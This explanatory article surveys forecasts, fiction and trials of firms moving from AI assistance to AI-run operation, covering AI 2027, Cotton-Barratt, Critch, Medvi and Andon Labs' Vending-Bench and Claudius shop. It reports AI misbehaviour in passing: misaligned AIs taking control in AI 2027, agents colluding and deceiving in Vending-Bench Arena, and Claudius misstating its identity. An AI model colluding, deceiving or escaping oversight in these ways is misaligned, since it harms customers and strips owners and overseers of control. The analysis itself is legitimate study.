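# Stories of companies passing from AI assistance to full AI operation

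## What these stories describe and how to compare them

Over the past two decades, forecasters, economists, novelists and management consultants have described how a company might go from using artificial intelligence (AI) as a helper to running on it entirely. Most of their stories begin with an ordinary firm whose staff consult a program. Many end with a firm that has no human workers, and a few go on to a firm that no person directs or owns. Some follow a single AI laboratory for a few years, others a whole economy for decades. The stories also serve different purposes, so a date may be a serious prediction or just part of the setting.

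### Who does what in a company

An imaginary distributor of industrial parts with about sixty employees sells bearings, pumps, seals and the relief valves that let steam out of a boiler before the pressure bursts it. Workers take orders, pack boxes and drive the vans. Managers assign and check that work. The chief executive sets the plan for the year and answers to a board of directors, which approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders own the firm, elect the board and take the profits. The firm also deals with outside suppliers, customers (mostly factories) and a safety regulator that can fine it or order a product off the market.

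All of these people make the firm respond to human wishes, some on purpose and some without thinking about it. A customer who distrusts the valves buys elsewhere, and a supplier can refuse to deal. The regulator enforces rules that elected politicians made. Shareholders and directors can change the firm's course directly. Workers can strike or leave, and they also have an informal veto. The online essay *Liberty by Design* points out that institutions often avoid breaking the law because an employee might refuse the task or tell the public about it.

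Managers are a special case because owners choose to give them control. The legal paper *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that owners do this because managers can adapt when something unexpected happens. That reason weakens where a computer can work out the right decision, and owners could then pass even the overall monitoring to machines.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) count boycotts, strikes and the choice of employer among the deliberate ways people steer an economy. They think firms' dependence on people matters more. Because firms need people to do the work and buy the product, they mostly end up offering things people want.

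### Two terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal on its own, using software tools. A chatbot drafts the distributor's order for bearings when a buyer asks, while an agent notices that bearings are running low, compares prices, places the order, enters it in the accounts and contacts the supplier if the delivery is late. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from 2025, places the shift from chatbots to agents in that year. In its account, the AIs of 2024 could turn bullet points into emails, while those of 2025 "function more like employees".

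A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes systems that at first take some actions that conflict with human goals and later actively pursue different goals. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for the degree to which any system, including a market or a state, satisfies what humans want. In their usage, a company can be misaligned even if every AI inside it follows its instructions exactly.

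### Six stages, and one bad batch of valves

The six stages below come from none of the stories. They are a yardstick for comparing them, and they track who still does what.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Answers questions and drafts | Do the work and consult AI |
| 2, delegation | Carries out whole tasks | Assign the tasks and check them |
| 3, AI management | Assigns and checks the work | Set the goals, and perhaps still do some of the work |
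| 4, company without employees | Does all the work and management | Remain only as directors and owners |
| 5, closed production loop | Runs companies that buy from and sell to one another | May own and direct these companies, which need no human supplier or customer |
| 6, self-owning company | Runs the company | Hold no enforceable claim to control it or its profits |

A company has reached Stage 6 if no court or official can enforce any person's claim to it, even if someone still holds a share certificate.

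Suppose a new foundry offers the distributor relief valves at 40% below the usual price, but some of them stick at high pressure. Buying them would raise this quarter's profit and eventually injure somebody.

At Stage 1, a buyer asks an AI to compare quotations, and the AI ranks the new foundry top. The buyer reads the test certificates, finds them thin and calls the foundry. Even if she misses the problem, almost anyone else in the building could stop the purchase. Her manager may query the price, or a warehouse worker may notice the rough casting.

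By Stage 2 an agent places all the routine orders, and the buyer who used to place forty a day now skims a list of four hundred. She can stop an order if she happens to open it. Large companies already acknowledge this risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a report in which Salesforce warned that its AI could send emails "that a sales manager may not have reviewed or approved". A company can reach this stage without planning to. In *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025), customer service systems begin by drafting replies for staff, then handle whole categories of enquiry, and may eventually eliminate tiers of staff. Gains in response time and cost per conversation justify each step.

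At Stage 3 an AI draws up the rosters, sets the targets and checks the purchasing agent's work. It measures all this against the chief executive's goals of raising the margin by two points and keeping returned goods below 1%. Customers don't return a sticking valve until a boiler fails, so the purchase scores well. Warehouse staff can still refuse to ship the valves, but their complaint now goes to a program. The chief executive or the board could stop the sale if they heard about the problem.

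In stage 4, robots replace the warehouse staff and unpack the crates, so no employee remains who might refuse or call a newspaper. Five directors read a monthly report that an AI wrote. They can still cancel the contract, replace the software or close the firm, and the shareholders can still replace them. But the directors have no ordinary way of hearing about the valves. The person most likely to notice the fault is now an outsider, such as a customer's engineer or the regulator's inspector.

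At Stage 5 the engineer is gone too. The foundry, the distributor and the boiler maker run without employees and trade with one another. The boiler maker's purchasing system accepts the valves if the saving exceeds the expected cost of failures, and no human customer is left to take their business elsewhere. Directors, shareholders and the regulator keep their legal powers, but an order to stop one firm interrupts all the firms that depend on it.

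At Stage 6, the last shares have passed to a trust whose terms only the company's software can change. The company has no director to persuade or owner to sue. A state could still ban the valves or seize the warehouse if it had the means and the will.

### The stories

These are the main works that describe some part of this passage.

- Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, traced in *Ascended Economy* (2016) how the automation of investment, governance and labour could together produce corporations "controlled by nobody but themselves".
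- Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) a "production web", his name for a self-sufficient network of automated companies that trade with one another.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt's *A brief history of the automated corporation* (2024), with the subtitle *Looking back from 2041*, is an imaginary history of firms that automate their workflows, then their managers and in many cases their remaining workers.
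- Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander wrote *AI 2027* (2025), in which a fictional laboratory called OpenBrain automates its own research.
- Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, worked out in *The Age of Em* (2016) an economy of "ems", software copies of particular human brains.
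- Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare states and firms that earn from AI with states that live on oil.
- In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), firms automate one department at a time until clusters of automated companies deal only with each other.
- Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025), in *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, an article from the consulting firm BCG, forecast a firm with an AI chief executive and no employees.
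- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted a billion-dollar company with one person in it, which the blog (Roughly) Daily sets beside the journalist Evan Ratliff's attempt to build a fully automated venture.
- Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, warns of "algorithmic corporations" that exploit labour and manipulate prices, and argues that governments have the tools to prevent them.
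- Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) includes companies that run as software.

Few of these stories go through the stages in order. In *Looking back from 2041*, the first companies without workers appear in 2032, but they are "mostly gimmicks" whose human boards do much of the managing. Automated management spreads through ordinary firms only in the following years, and many of those firms keep employing people for physical tasks until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. So a few firms reach Stage 4 before most have reached Stage 3. Critch wrote one version of his story in which software replaces managers early and another in which it replaces engineers first, and he argues that competition leads to the same end in both. In both versions, the trading network forms among companies that still have some human staff, so Stage 5 begins before Stage 4 is complete.

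*AI 2027* makes the largest jump. In early 2027, every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs, which is Stage 2. By 2030, in the darker of its two endings, AI systems control practically everything, though people may still hold the formal right to approve decisions. Nobody has transferred any shares, but the owners can no longer enforce their claims, so the company is at Stage 6 by the test of enforceability.

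A single firm can also be at several stages at once. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay objected that "management" covers many tasks, and that software may be able to allocate work long before it can set strategy. A small company that cannot afford a project manager might accept a mediocre automated one. The distributor could therefore have AI managing its warehouse but only assisting its board, a difference that is lost when a story gives one date for "automated management".

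### What each kind of text can be held to

A scenario written as a forecast gives dates that readers can check. *AI 2027* aimed for "predictive accuracy" and named 2027 as the most likely year for AI that surpasses people generally, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. They estimated that, across the measurable predictions, progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a standard test of software repair was 74.5%, below the 85% predicted for mid-2025.

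Grading the forecast involved judgement. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace when compared with a graph the forecasters had published with an error in it, but at 1.04 times the pace their model actually implied. The year they graded was also easier to forecast than later ones. The scenario itself describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than its forecast for the period after that, when the handover of control takes place.

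The details of a story deserve less weight than its main line, and refuting one detail does not refute the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to get the large points right and then had to fill in details that they thought individually unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs acquire in the story.

A cautionary tale is not meant to predict dates, so it is better judged by whether each step follows from the one before. Critch's production web is a cautionary tale, and so is Cotton-Barratt's history, which gives precise years but which he says is not a prediction. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers two questions for testing policy proposals, and they also suit these stories. The first is "what happens next?" The second is whether the imagined world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has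 already done whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing.

If a story has governments let automated companies take over manufacturing, a reader should ask why they would. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, several governments pass laws that require human oversight, and other countries then offer tax incentives to attract the companies, which bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. This step passes the equilibrium test because each government has a reason for what it does. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project post objected that real governments often act on ego or whim, so a story can fail the test and still come true.

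Hanson's book is an economic thought experiment. It assumes one technology and derives what markets would do with it, so a critic can dispute the assumption or the derivation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and states serve people because they need them, a causal claim that can be checked directly against evidence. Drago and Laine compare AI revenue to oil revenue, so their argument is only as strong as the similarity between the two. A novel doesn't have to be backed by argument or evidence. It is useful here because it can show arrangements that nobody has built, and a lawyer can then say whether any existing law would allow them.

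Business forecasts deserve more suspicion than their plain tone suggests. Lukic and colleagues report that in April 2025 Microsoft expected every organisation to start becoming a "frontier firm" within five years, with agents doing the work under human oversight. The forecast has a deadline, but it can hardly fail because organisations only have to "start" the change by then. Microsoft, which sells the agents, and BCG, which sells advice about them, also have a commercial interest in such forecasts. BCG's own researchers call the AI-only firm "nascent and conceptual".

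Two other kinds of scenario tell similar stories for different purposes. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, sets out five futures without estimating how likely any of them is. In one, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, and in another, AI pushes them out. The fair test of such a set is whether each future is coherent and whether the five differ enough to expose a weak policy. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work by the AI Futures Project team, is a proposal rather than a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, so events could depart from it completely without showing that it was bad advice.

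Any of these texts can mislead by being vivid. AI Futures Project concedes that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and that a scenario does not show which of its parts the authors are sure of. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), a think-tank study of scenario planning, warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more prone to anchoring, in which a first estimate distorts later ones. Someone who had read only Cotton-Barratt would expect the automated firms of 2041 to have human boards and to cause less of the harm that ends up in court than the firms they replaced, while someone who had read only Critch would expect directors who cannot tell what their companies are doing, and eventually no people at all.

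## From automated tasks to automated management inside one company

Cotton-Barratt's history, published in his online newsletter *Strange Cities* on 4 November 2024, follows ordinary firms that gradually lose their managers without anyone deciding that they should. He tells it as a series of business decisions, most of which save money.

### How the firms of 2041 got there

In the mid to late 2020s, AI becomes fairly reliable at many tasks, and staff start to consult it every day. Companies also begin to record exactly what they want from each task. At the valve distributor, a buyer might note her reason whenever she turned down a quotation, and after two years the firm would have several thousand examples of good and bad purchases.

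Managers then redesign the work around what AI does well. Suppose the distributor's customers order by email, by phone and by sending photographs of handwritten lists. The software has trouble reading the photographs but easily processes an online form, so a manager moves the customers to the form. Fewer orders now need a person, though the AI has not improved. In the history, firms often do this with off-the-shelf software, and they steer more and more work into the routes they have already automated.

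By the early to mid 2030s, firms use AI, or consultants who rely on it, to advise them on what to automate next. For a while, human experts watch the automated processes and correct mistakes. Then firms automate the checking as well, or find that they can do without it. People make only the high-level decisions about how the workflows fit together and connect with the remaining human work. Firms reach this point, Stage 3, without appointing an AI manager.

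The worker-free companies of 2032 do poorly, but they show that the idea can work, and within a few years many ordinary firms have nobody between the board and the remaining workers. Firms with slow-moving leaders can't match the new prices, and many of them close in the middle and late 2030s. The job losses cause much anger, but it doesn't reverse the trend.

People keep designing new workflows after AI has taken over running the old ones. Management consultancies are the first to automate this design work because they have the best records of what has worked. By 2041 AI proposes the business case for most new companies and builds their core systems. The law still requires human directors everywhere except in two small countries, and some countries also require human officers (the executives who formally run the company). These directors and officers increasingly let AI do much or all of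 their work.

### Workflows instead of an artificial manager

Cotton-Barratt opens with firms that call on specialised AI systems briefly, inside a fixed process. He rejects the common expectation that AI laboratories would build person-like agents and companies would then put them to work. His account is plausible because, by the time AI can take over a whole job, firms have already divided the job into pieces and recorded what a good result looks like for each. Doing one of these pieces doesn't require remembering last month or having a view of the whole company.

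Some recent experience fits this. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, a blog post from late 2026, reports that in many companies a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole has not sped up. The blog's own team added Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its workplace chat as a member. Claude took orders from everyone, and nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator. The productivity figures come from conversations with executives, not measurements. Still, they suggest that somebody has to redesign a company before AI is much use to it as a whole, and redesigning it is the job of Cotton-Barratt's managers.

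Other evidence counts against his view. Lukic and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 could keep working on a multi-step task for more than 30 hours, compared with seven for an earlier model. Firms can therefore already buy general agents that run for a long time, though most have not yet reshaped their work. *The future of the firm* considers AI that enters the organisation chart beneath people, beside them or between them. Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees writing in a personal capacity, published it on OpenAI's essay platform, *Intelligence Age*, on 28 October 2026. According to a Korean summary of the essay, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), their main claim is that broad AI is harder to build than narrow AI but easier to adopt. Front-line staff have to take up a narrow tool themselves, whereas an executive can bring in AI that does a whole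 team's work. If that's right, a firm could reach Stage 3 by buying AI that does a department's work, without years of redesign.

A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay raised a related doubt. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, the transition could be so short that carefully built workflows are out of date almost as soon as firms adopt them.

### Why the story stays mild

No AI system in these firms lasts long enough to pursue its own aims, so none has a reason to deceive the board. Mistakes also come to light while people are still watching. Governments keep functioning too. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of management software liable, sometimes criminally, if their services help a client break the law, and the main suppliers then refuse such work. Regulators break up conglomerates more readily than before, because splitting an automated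 firm usually wastes less. Estonia also starts to automate its regulators.

Cotton-Barratt stipulates most of this without arguing for it, and he deliberately leaves some problems unresolved. Small suppliers sell second-rate software without scruples, go bankrupt when a client is caught, and still make money for their owners on average. In some countries nearly all firms run on the same management software, so one fault could affect them all at once. His reassuring statistic, that automated firms cause less harm that people can sue over, leaves out harm that nobody can trace to a firm. His own outlook may be darker than the story's. In April 2025 he and Raymond Douglas published *Disempowerment spirals* in the same newsletter, with a subtitle referring to "a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe".

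### The ladders that companies publish

Microsoft, BCG and OpenAI have each described paths that partly overlap. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes three phases in the development of a "Frontier Firm". AI starts as an assistant. Agents then join teams as "digital colleagues" and carry out specific tasks at people's direction. Finally, people set the direction for agents that run entire business processes, and check in as needed. In a supply chain, for example, agents would handle logistics from end to end while people dealt with exceptions and managed supplier relationships. Microsoft expects many organisations to be in all three phases at once.

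A year later, Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) described four patterns of working with AI, based on what the person does. An author writes with some help from AI, an editor corrects its drafts, a director hands over whole tasks, and an orchestrator designs a system in which several agents work in parallel and pass exceptions up. Microsoft says companies should not aim to move every process to the orchestrator pattern. The paper presents people as leading in all four patterns, but the orchestrator pattern is already close to Stage 3 because the agents decide what counts as an exception. If an agent sees nothing wrong with the cheap valves, it won't report them to the orchestrator.

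BCG's ladder begins roughly where Microsoft's ends. In its AI-only firm, an AI chief executive sets the strategy, a lead agent in each department assigns tasks and adds or removes agents, and specialised agents do the work. Lukic and colleagues expect such a firm to save on wages and to revise its strategy weekly. They also see an advantage in the chief executive's decisions spreading through the agents with "perfect alignment and zero resistance". Resistance from staff, however, might have stopped the valves at Stage 2. The article ends by asking whether society wants such firms, and BCG names loss of human control over large parts of the economy as a possible result.

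OpenAI's scale for AI progress rates what AI can do, not how much of a company it runs. The company's leaders showed staff the five levels in July 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can aid in invention) and organizations (AI that can do the work of an organization). According to Quartz, the agents at the middle level act for "several days" on a user's behalf. AI could reach the top level while every company still employed people, and the list doesn't specify who would be in charge. Axios noted that it also doesn't mention AI that acts without human direction. For OpenAI itself, Agarwal (2026) reports in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* that Altman, the chief executive, ultimately wants to hand leadership to an AI system.

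| Stage | History from 2041 | Microsoft's Frontier Firm | BCG's AI-only firm | OpenAI's five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Staff consult AI in the late 2020s | Assistant phase; author and editor | Left out | Chatbots, reasoners |
| 2, delegation | Automated workflows that people watch | Digital colleagues; director | Only as advice to existing firms | Agents |
| 3, AI management | Spreads in the years after 2032 | Agents run whole processes; orchestrator | Only as a layer inside the Stage 4 firm | Left out |
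| 4, company without employees | Gimmicks in 2032, more common after cheap robots | Left out | The AI-only firm itself | Organizations |
| 5, closed production loop | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| 6, self-owning company | A tiny fraction of companies by 2041 | Left out | Left out | Left out |

OpenAI's "innovators" fit none of the stages, because inventing is a skill that a firm could use at any stage. BCG comes closest to Stage 5 when it imagines business "ecosystems" dominated by AI, but existing human firms still supply factories, trust and oversight in them.

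The biggest gap is ownership. Microsoft writes about leaders and employees. BCG describes human founders who set the mission and take on the legal duties, but doesn't address how shareholders would check or remove an AI chief executive. In OpenAI's case, the gap had financial implications. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that OpenAI's ladder never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the company's structure at the time, its board decided when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence didn't cover AGI. Microsoft's rights to the most valuable systems therefore depended on a threshold that wasn't on the ladder.

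### Errors along a chain of steps

Suppose the distributor handles an order in 20 steps, from reading the request to sending the invoice, and every step has to be right. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole order succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Out of 500 orders a week, about 90 would go wrong in the first case and about 320 in the second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows with the same calculation that at 99% per step, the chance of a faultless run drops below half at 69 steps. A success rate that is excellent for one task may therefore be far too low for a process of many steps that nobody checks.

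AI agents can make ordinary errors in real software. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a test on business applications in which Claude Opus 4.6 entered a bill with a date one day off. The agent noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, then moved on without checking that the correction had worked.

The multiplication assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, and both assumptions often fail. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 AI models on simulated office jobs in which programs exchange data, with up to 20 jobs in a chain. The models passed 93% of the single jobs and 74% of the 20-job chains, or 61% counting chains that no model passed. Success on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than multiplying the single-job rates would predict. Part of that gap may come from the test's design, since only some of the jobs depended on earlier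 ones.

In the same test, excluding the chains that no model passed, 77% of failed runs left the records in the correct state and failed only in delivering the final answer. At the distributor, that would be like shipping the right bearings but sending the customer the wrong confirmation. The models' rates of completing a job at least once in five tries were within seven points of each other, but their rates of completing it all five times differed by as much as 44 points. A firm that processes the same kind of order every day needs a model that succeeds consistently.

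Dependence between errors can also make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for GPT-4, an older model, whose software edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit, though harder tasks may explain part of the difference. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) tested a system that sends each step of a job to a cheaper or more expensive model. Multiplication predicted 77.5% success, but the system achieved 25%, in a pilot of only 21 tasks with a known confound. *GraphFlow* (2026) points out that in clinics, one outage can make many steps fail together, while retries and human staff rescue other steps.

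So a great deal depends on how well somebody or something catches the errors, and at Stage 3 that is AI. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) offers a simple model of such checking. Let p be the chance that a step is right. The checker flags a share c of the wrong steps and repairs a share r of those it flags. It also flags a share f of the correct steps and spoils a share b of those. The new chance that a step is right is

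p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Suppose p = 95% and the checker catches 80% of errors, repairs 80% of those, wrongly flags 5% of good steps and spoils a fifth of the steps it wrongly flags. Each step is then right 97.25% of the time, and the 20-step order succeeds 57% of the time, compared with 36% without a checker. A worse checker, which catches half the errors, repairs half of those, wrongly flags 10% of good steps and spoils 30% of those, lowers the success rate to 26%, so the firm would do better without it.

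These rates are invented for illustration, and the paper's claim that checking matters most on long chains is a hypothesis still to be tested. But the model shows what must hold for Cotton-Barratt to be right that firms could automate their supervision or drop it. Automated checkers would have to find errors, including the rare, expensive ones, and leave correct work alone. An AI checker that judges quotations on price, as the purchasing agent does, may approve the valves every time.

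### The human officer

Lukic and colleagues point out that no country recognises AI as a legal person. An AI system therefore can't lead a company, sign binding documents or take on fiduciary duties, the legal obligations to act in the company's interest. The nearest exception they mention is the United Arab Emirates, which permits AI observers on boards. An AI that succeeded Altman would need a human to hold the post formally. Where the law requires a human officer, a company can't quite reach Stage 4 because it must keep one person.

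That one person may not change much. A law can require someone to hold the post, but it is much harder to require that she understand what she signs. The duty does give a court somebody to hold responsible, and an officer who might have to pay damages has a reason to ask for the boiler tests. But it is hard for her to know which of several hundred documents to open. Microsoft's 2025 report acknowledges this problem, warning that too many agents per person overwhelm the human capacity for judgement. Cotton-Barratt's officers respond to it by asking another AI.

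### Work that waits for robots

Robots already help to fulfil about 75% of Amazon's orders, according to Lukic and colleagues, but they haven't replaced people in work that needs dexterity or on-the-spot judgement. Many also run on instructions written in advance, so they are hard for an AI manager to redirect. BCG therefore expects the first AI-only firms to appear in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing. In many of Cotton-Barratt's firms, too, people keep doing physical work after AI has taken over management. The distributor replaces its managers before its packers, whereas firms in *The Intelligence Curse* replace junior staff first.

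A firm can work around the lack of robots, though. BCG suggests that existing companies could handle manufacturing and deliveries for AI-only ones. If the distributor hands its warehouse to a contractor, it will have no employees of its own, but thirty people on the contractor's payroll will still pack its boxes. These workers could refuse to ship the valves, but they would know less about the valves, and their employer would risk losing a client. A shortage of robots therefore holds back Stage 5, which allows no human suppliers, far more than Stage 4.

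## The one-person billion-dollar company and trials of AI-run businesses

Some founders expect that a company could grow very large with only one person in it if it contracts out its physical work in this way and gives its office work to AI. Altman made the best-known forecast in an interview with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. According to Confino (2024), Altman said that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on the first year there would be a one-person billion-dollar company. Armstrong quotes a longer version, in which Altman also expected ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations "pretty soon".

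Unlike Altman, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, named a year. Eastern Eye reports that at Anthropic's 2026 developer conference he said the first such company could emerge before the end of that year and that "we're actually on track". Anthropic sells AI to the founders who would start such a company, so Amodei has a commercial interest in his forecast, as Microsoft does in its own.

### What would count

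Altman was talking about valuation, the price that investors put on a whole company. An investor who pays $50 million for 5% of the shares values the company at $1 billion, even if it has hardly sold anything. Valuation is different from sales, and both are different from a "run rate", which is recent sales projected over a full year. Sales of $150 million in one month give a run rate of $1.8 billion. A middleman's sales also include money it must pass on to its suppliers, so a company could sell a billion dollars' worth of goods and be worth far less.

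The term "one person" is just as loose. In Confino's account it means a founder who has never hired an employee, but she may use any number of contractors. The founder still chooses the product and the suppliers, signs the contracts and answers for the company in court. If she also hands tasks to agents and checks the results, the company is only at Stage 2, however much it is worth.

### Medvi

The leading candidate so far is Medvi, which sells GLP-1 weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it from his house with $20,000 and a few AI tools. In April 2026 the *New York Times* profiled it as a $1.8 billion company with two employees, and Altman wrote in an email that he had won the bet, according to Moneywise. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* reports that the company sold $401 million in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026.

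Medvi doesn't meet either part of the forecast. Gallagher had hired his brother and used contractors, and the company had no official valuation because it had never raised outside money. The *Times* reporter acknowledged all this in a passage that Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* quotes. The $1.8 billion was a run rate that assumed early 2026 sales would continue.

AI did a lot of the office work. Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber* lists tools that wrote the website's code and text, chatbots and synthetic voices for customers, and agents that connected the systems. Established suppliers of telehealth (medical care by phone or internet) did much of the rest, and Gallagher handled marketing and sales.

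Most of the criticism concerns that marketing. Mediaweek reports that some doctors on the website did not exist and that others did not know Medvi was using their identities. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent the company a warning letter before the profile appeared. Techdirt also reports a class action over spam and a lawsuit against a key partner over claims that a major product doesn't work. Gallagher and Medvi replied that the FDA had sent an unprecedented number of such letters to dozens of firms. Futurism confirms this, though the letters to other firms do not clear Medvi.

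Buntz also found a notice on Medvi's website saying that AI might have generated some of its text and images and that the company did not vouch for their accuracy. At an ordinary drug seller, several people in marketing and compliance would see an advertisement before patients did, and any of them might refuse to run a picture of an invented doctor. Medvi had two people on its payroll. If the allegations are true, it may have moved quickly partly because no one there would object.

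### One worker or thousands

Medvi's payroll gives one answer to how many people it takes to run the company. Counting everyone who has any part in an order, from the pharmacist and the courier to the engineers who keep the AI and the card payments running, could give an answer in the thousands. Neither is much use. A fairer count assigns the company a portion of each supplier's staff, equal to the portion of that supplier's output that it buys:

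W = own staff + the sum, over all suppliers, of (share of output bought × supplier's staff)

Suppose the owner of the valve distributor dismisses all sixty employees and runs the office with rented AI. She buys the whole output of a warehouse contractor with 30 staff, 0.5% of the output of a courier firm with 2,000 staff (equivalent to 10 workers), and one hundred-thousandth of the output of software and payment firms that together employ 50,000 people (half a worker). With the owner herself, W comes to about 41. The figures are invented, but they show how a "one-person company" could still use about two-thirds of the labour of the firm it replaced. In this example, AI has removed about twenty jobs, and about forty have moved to other firms' payrolls. Nobody could do this calculation for Medvi unless its suppliers published their figures.

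Renting also changes who can stop the company. The owner has no staff who might refuse an order, but her AI supplier can cut off her access and her payment firm can freeze her account. Either could halt the company within a day without knowing anything about the valve business.

### Selling the company with nobody in it

Other firms sell software for what they call autonomous companies. Andon Labs, a start-up with a team of eight, has the most to show. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human oversight provides "a mirage". Lukas Petersson, who founded the company with Axel Backlund, described a narrower version to Fortune (2026), with zero human "decision-makers" but people still doing the physical work. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a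 Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say that such companies are coming regardless and that they would rather be the first to run one, while monitoring everything it does.

On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform for handing a business over to AI agents. The owner sets a general direction, and an agent called Andonos passes tasks to other agents that can use email, a phone line, a web browser and a bank account. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report, the owner gets updates from Andonos without dealing with the other agents, though she can step in at any level. On paper this is Stage 3, but Pion is open only to people on a waiting list, and Andon Labs acknowledges that its own businesses on the platform still lose money.

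Rival products require more work from the owner than their slogans suggest. Y Combinator's *Pazi* is advertised as agents that "run all operations in a company", but the user creates an agent for each job, gives it a goal such as 10,000 followers on X, and follows its progress. The user therefore manages every agent, which is Stage 2. General Intelligence, the maker of an assistant called Cofounder, aims to automate more. Its founder, Andrew Pignanelli, told TBPN Digest (2025) that he wants a customer's complaint to go to a coding agent, a testing agent, and then into the finished product without any person touching it. Fern Labs, which works on coordinating networks of agents, was more cautious. Edwards, speaking for the company, told Fortune (2025) that large firms might one day run with very few people or none, but that agents would first make existing workers more productive.

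Pancake, another vendor, claims that the main obstacle has been the "harness", the software around a model that gives it memory and lets it work without prompting. Pancake has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells harnesses, but Andon Labs' trials partly support it.

### A year in a simulated shop

Andon Labs began in late 2024 with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending machine business for a year, over tens of thousands of steps. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, the test grew out of work on dangerous capabilities. An AI that can earn money could spend it on aims its owners never chose.

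At first every model failed. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, tried to report a supposed hack of its bank account to the FBI as a financial cybercrime. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline. IntuitionLabs puts that baseline at $844 and reports average profits in the thousands of dollars for later models such as Grok 4. Every model's results varied from run to run, however, and some collapsed when the record of past events grew long. Scores have no upper limit, and new models keep raising the top score.

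*Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the launch, says that in Vending-Bench Arena, a version with several competing agents, the agents colluded and deceived from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. It says that Anthropic then adjusted the training of Opus 4.8, which deceived less. The agents had become competent enough to make money, but some did so in ways that a regulator would punish.

### Claudius and its manager

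In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they called Claudius, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Unlike simulated customers, Anthropic's staff sent it jokes and false legal claims. Andon Labs' employees filled the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

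Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days. For one night and the following morning, it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

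Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could fix many of the failures. It argued that an AI manager would only have to be competitive with people at a lower cost, not perfect.

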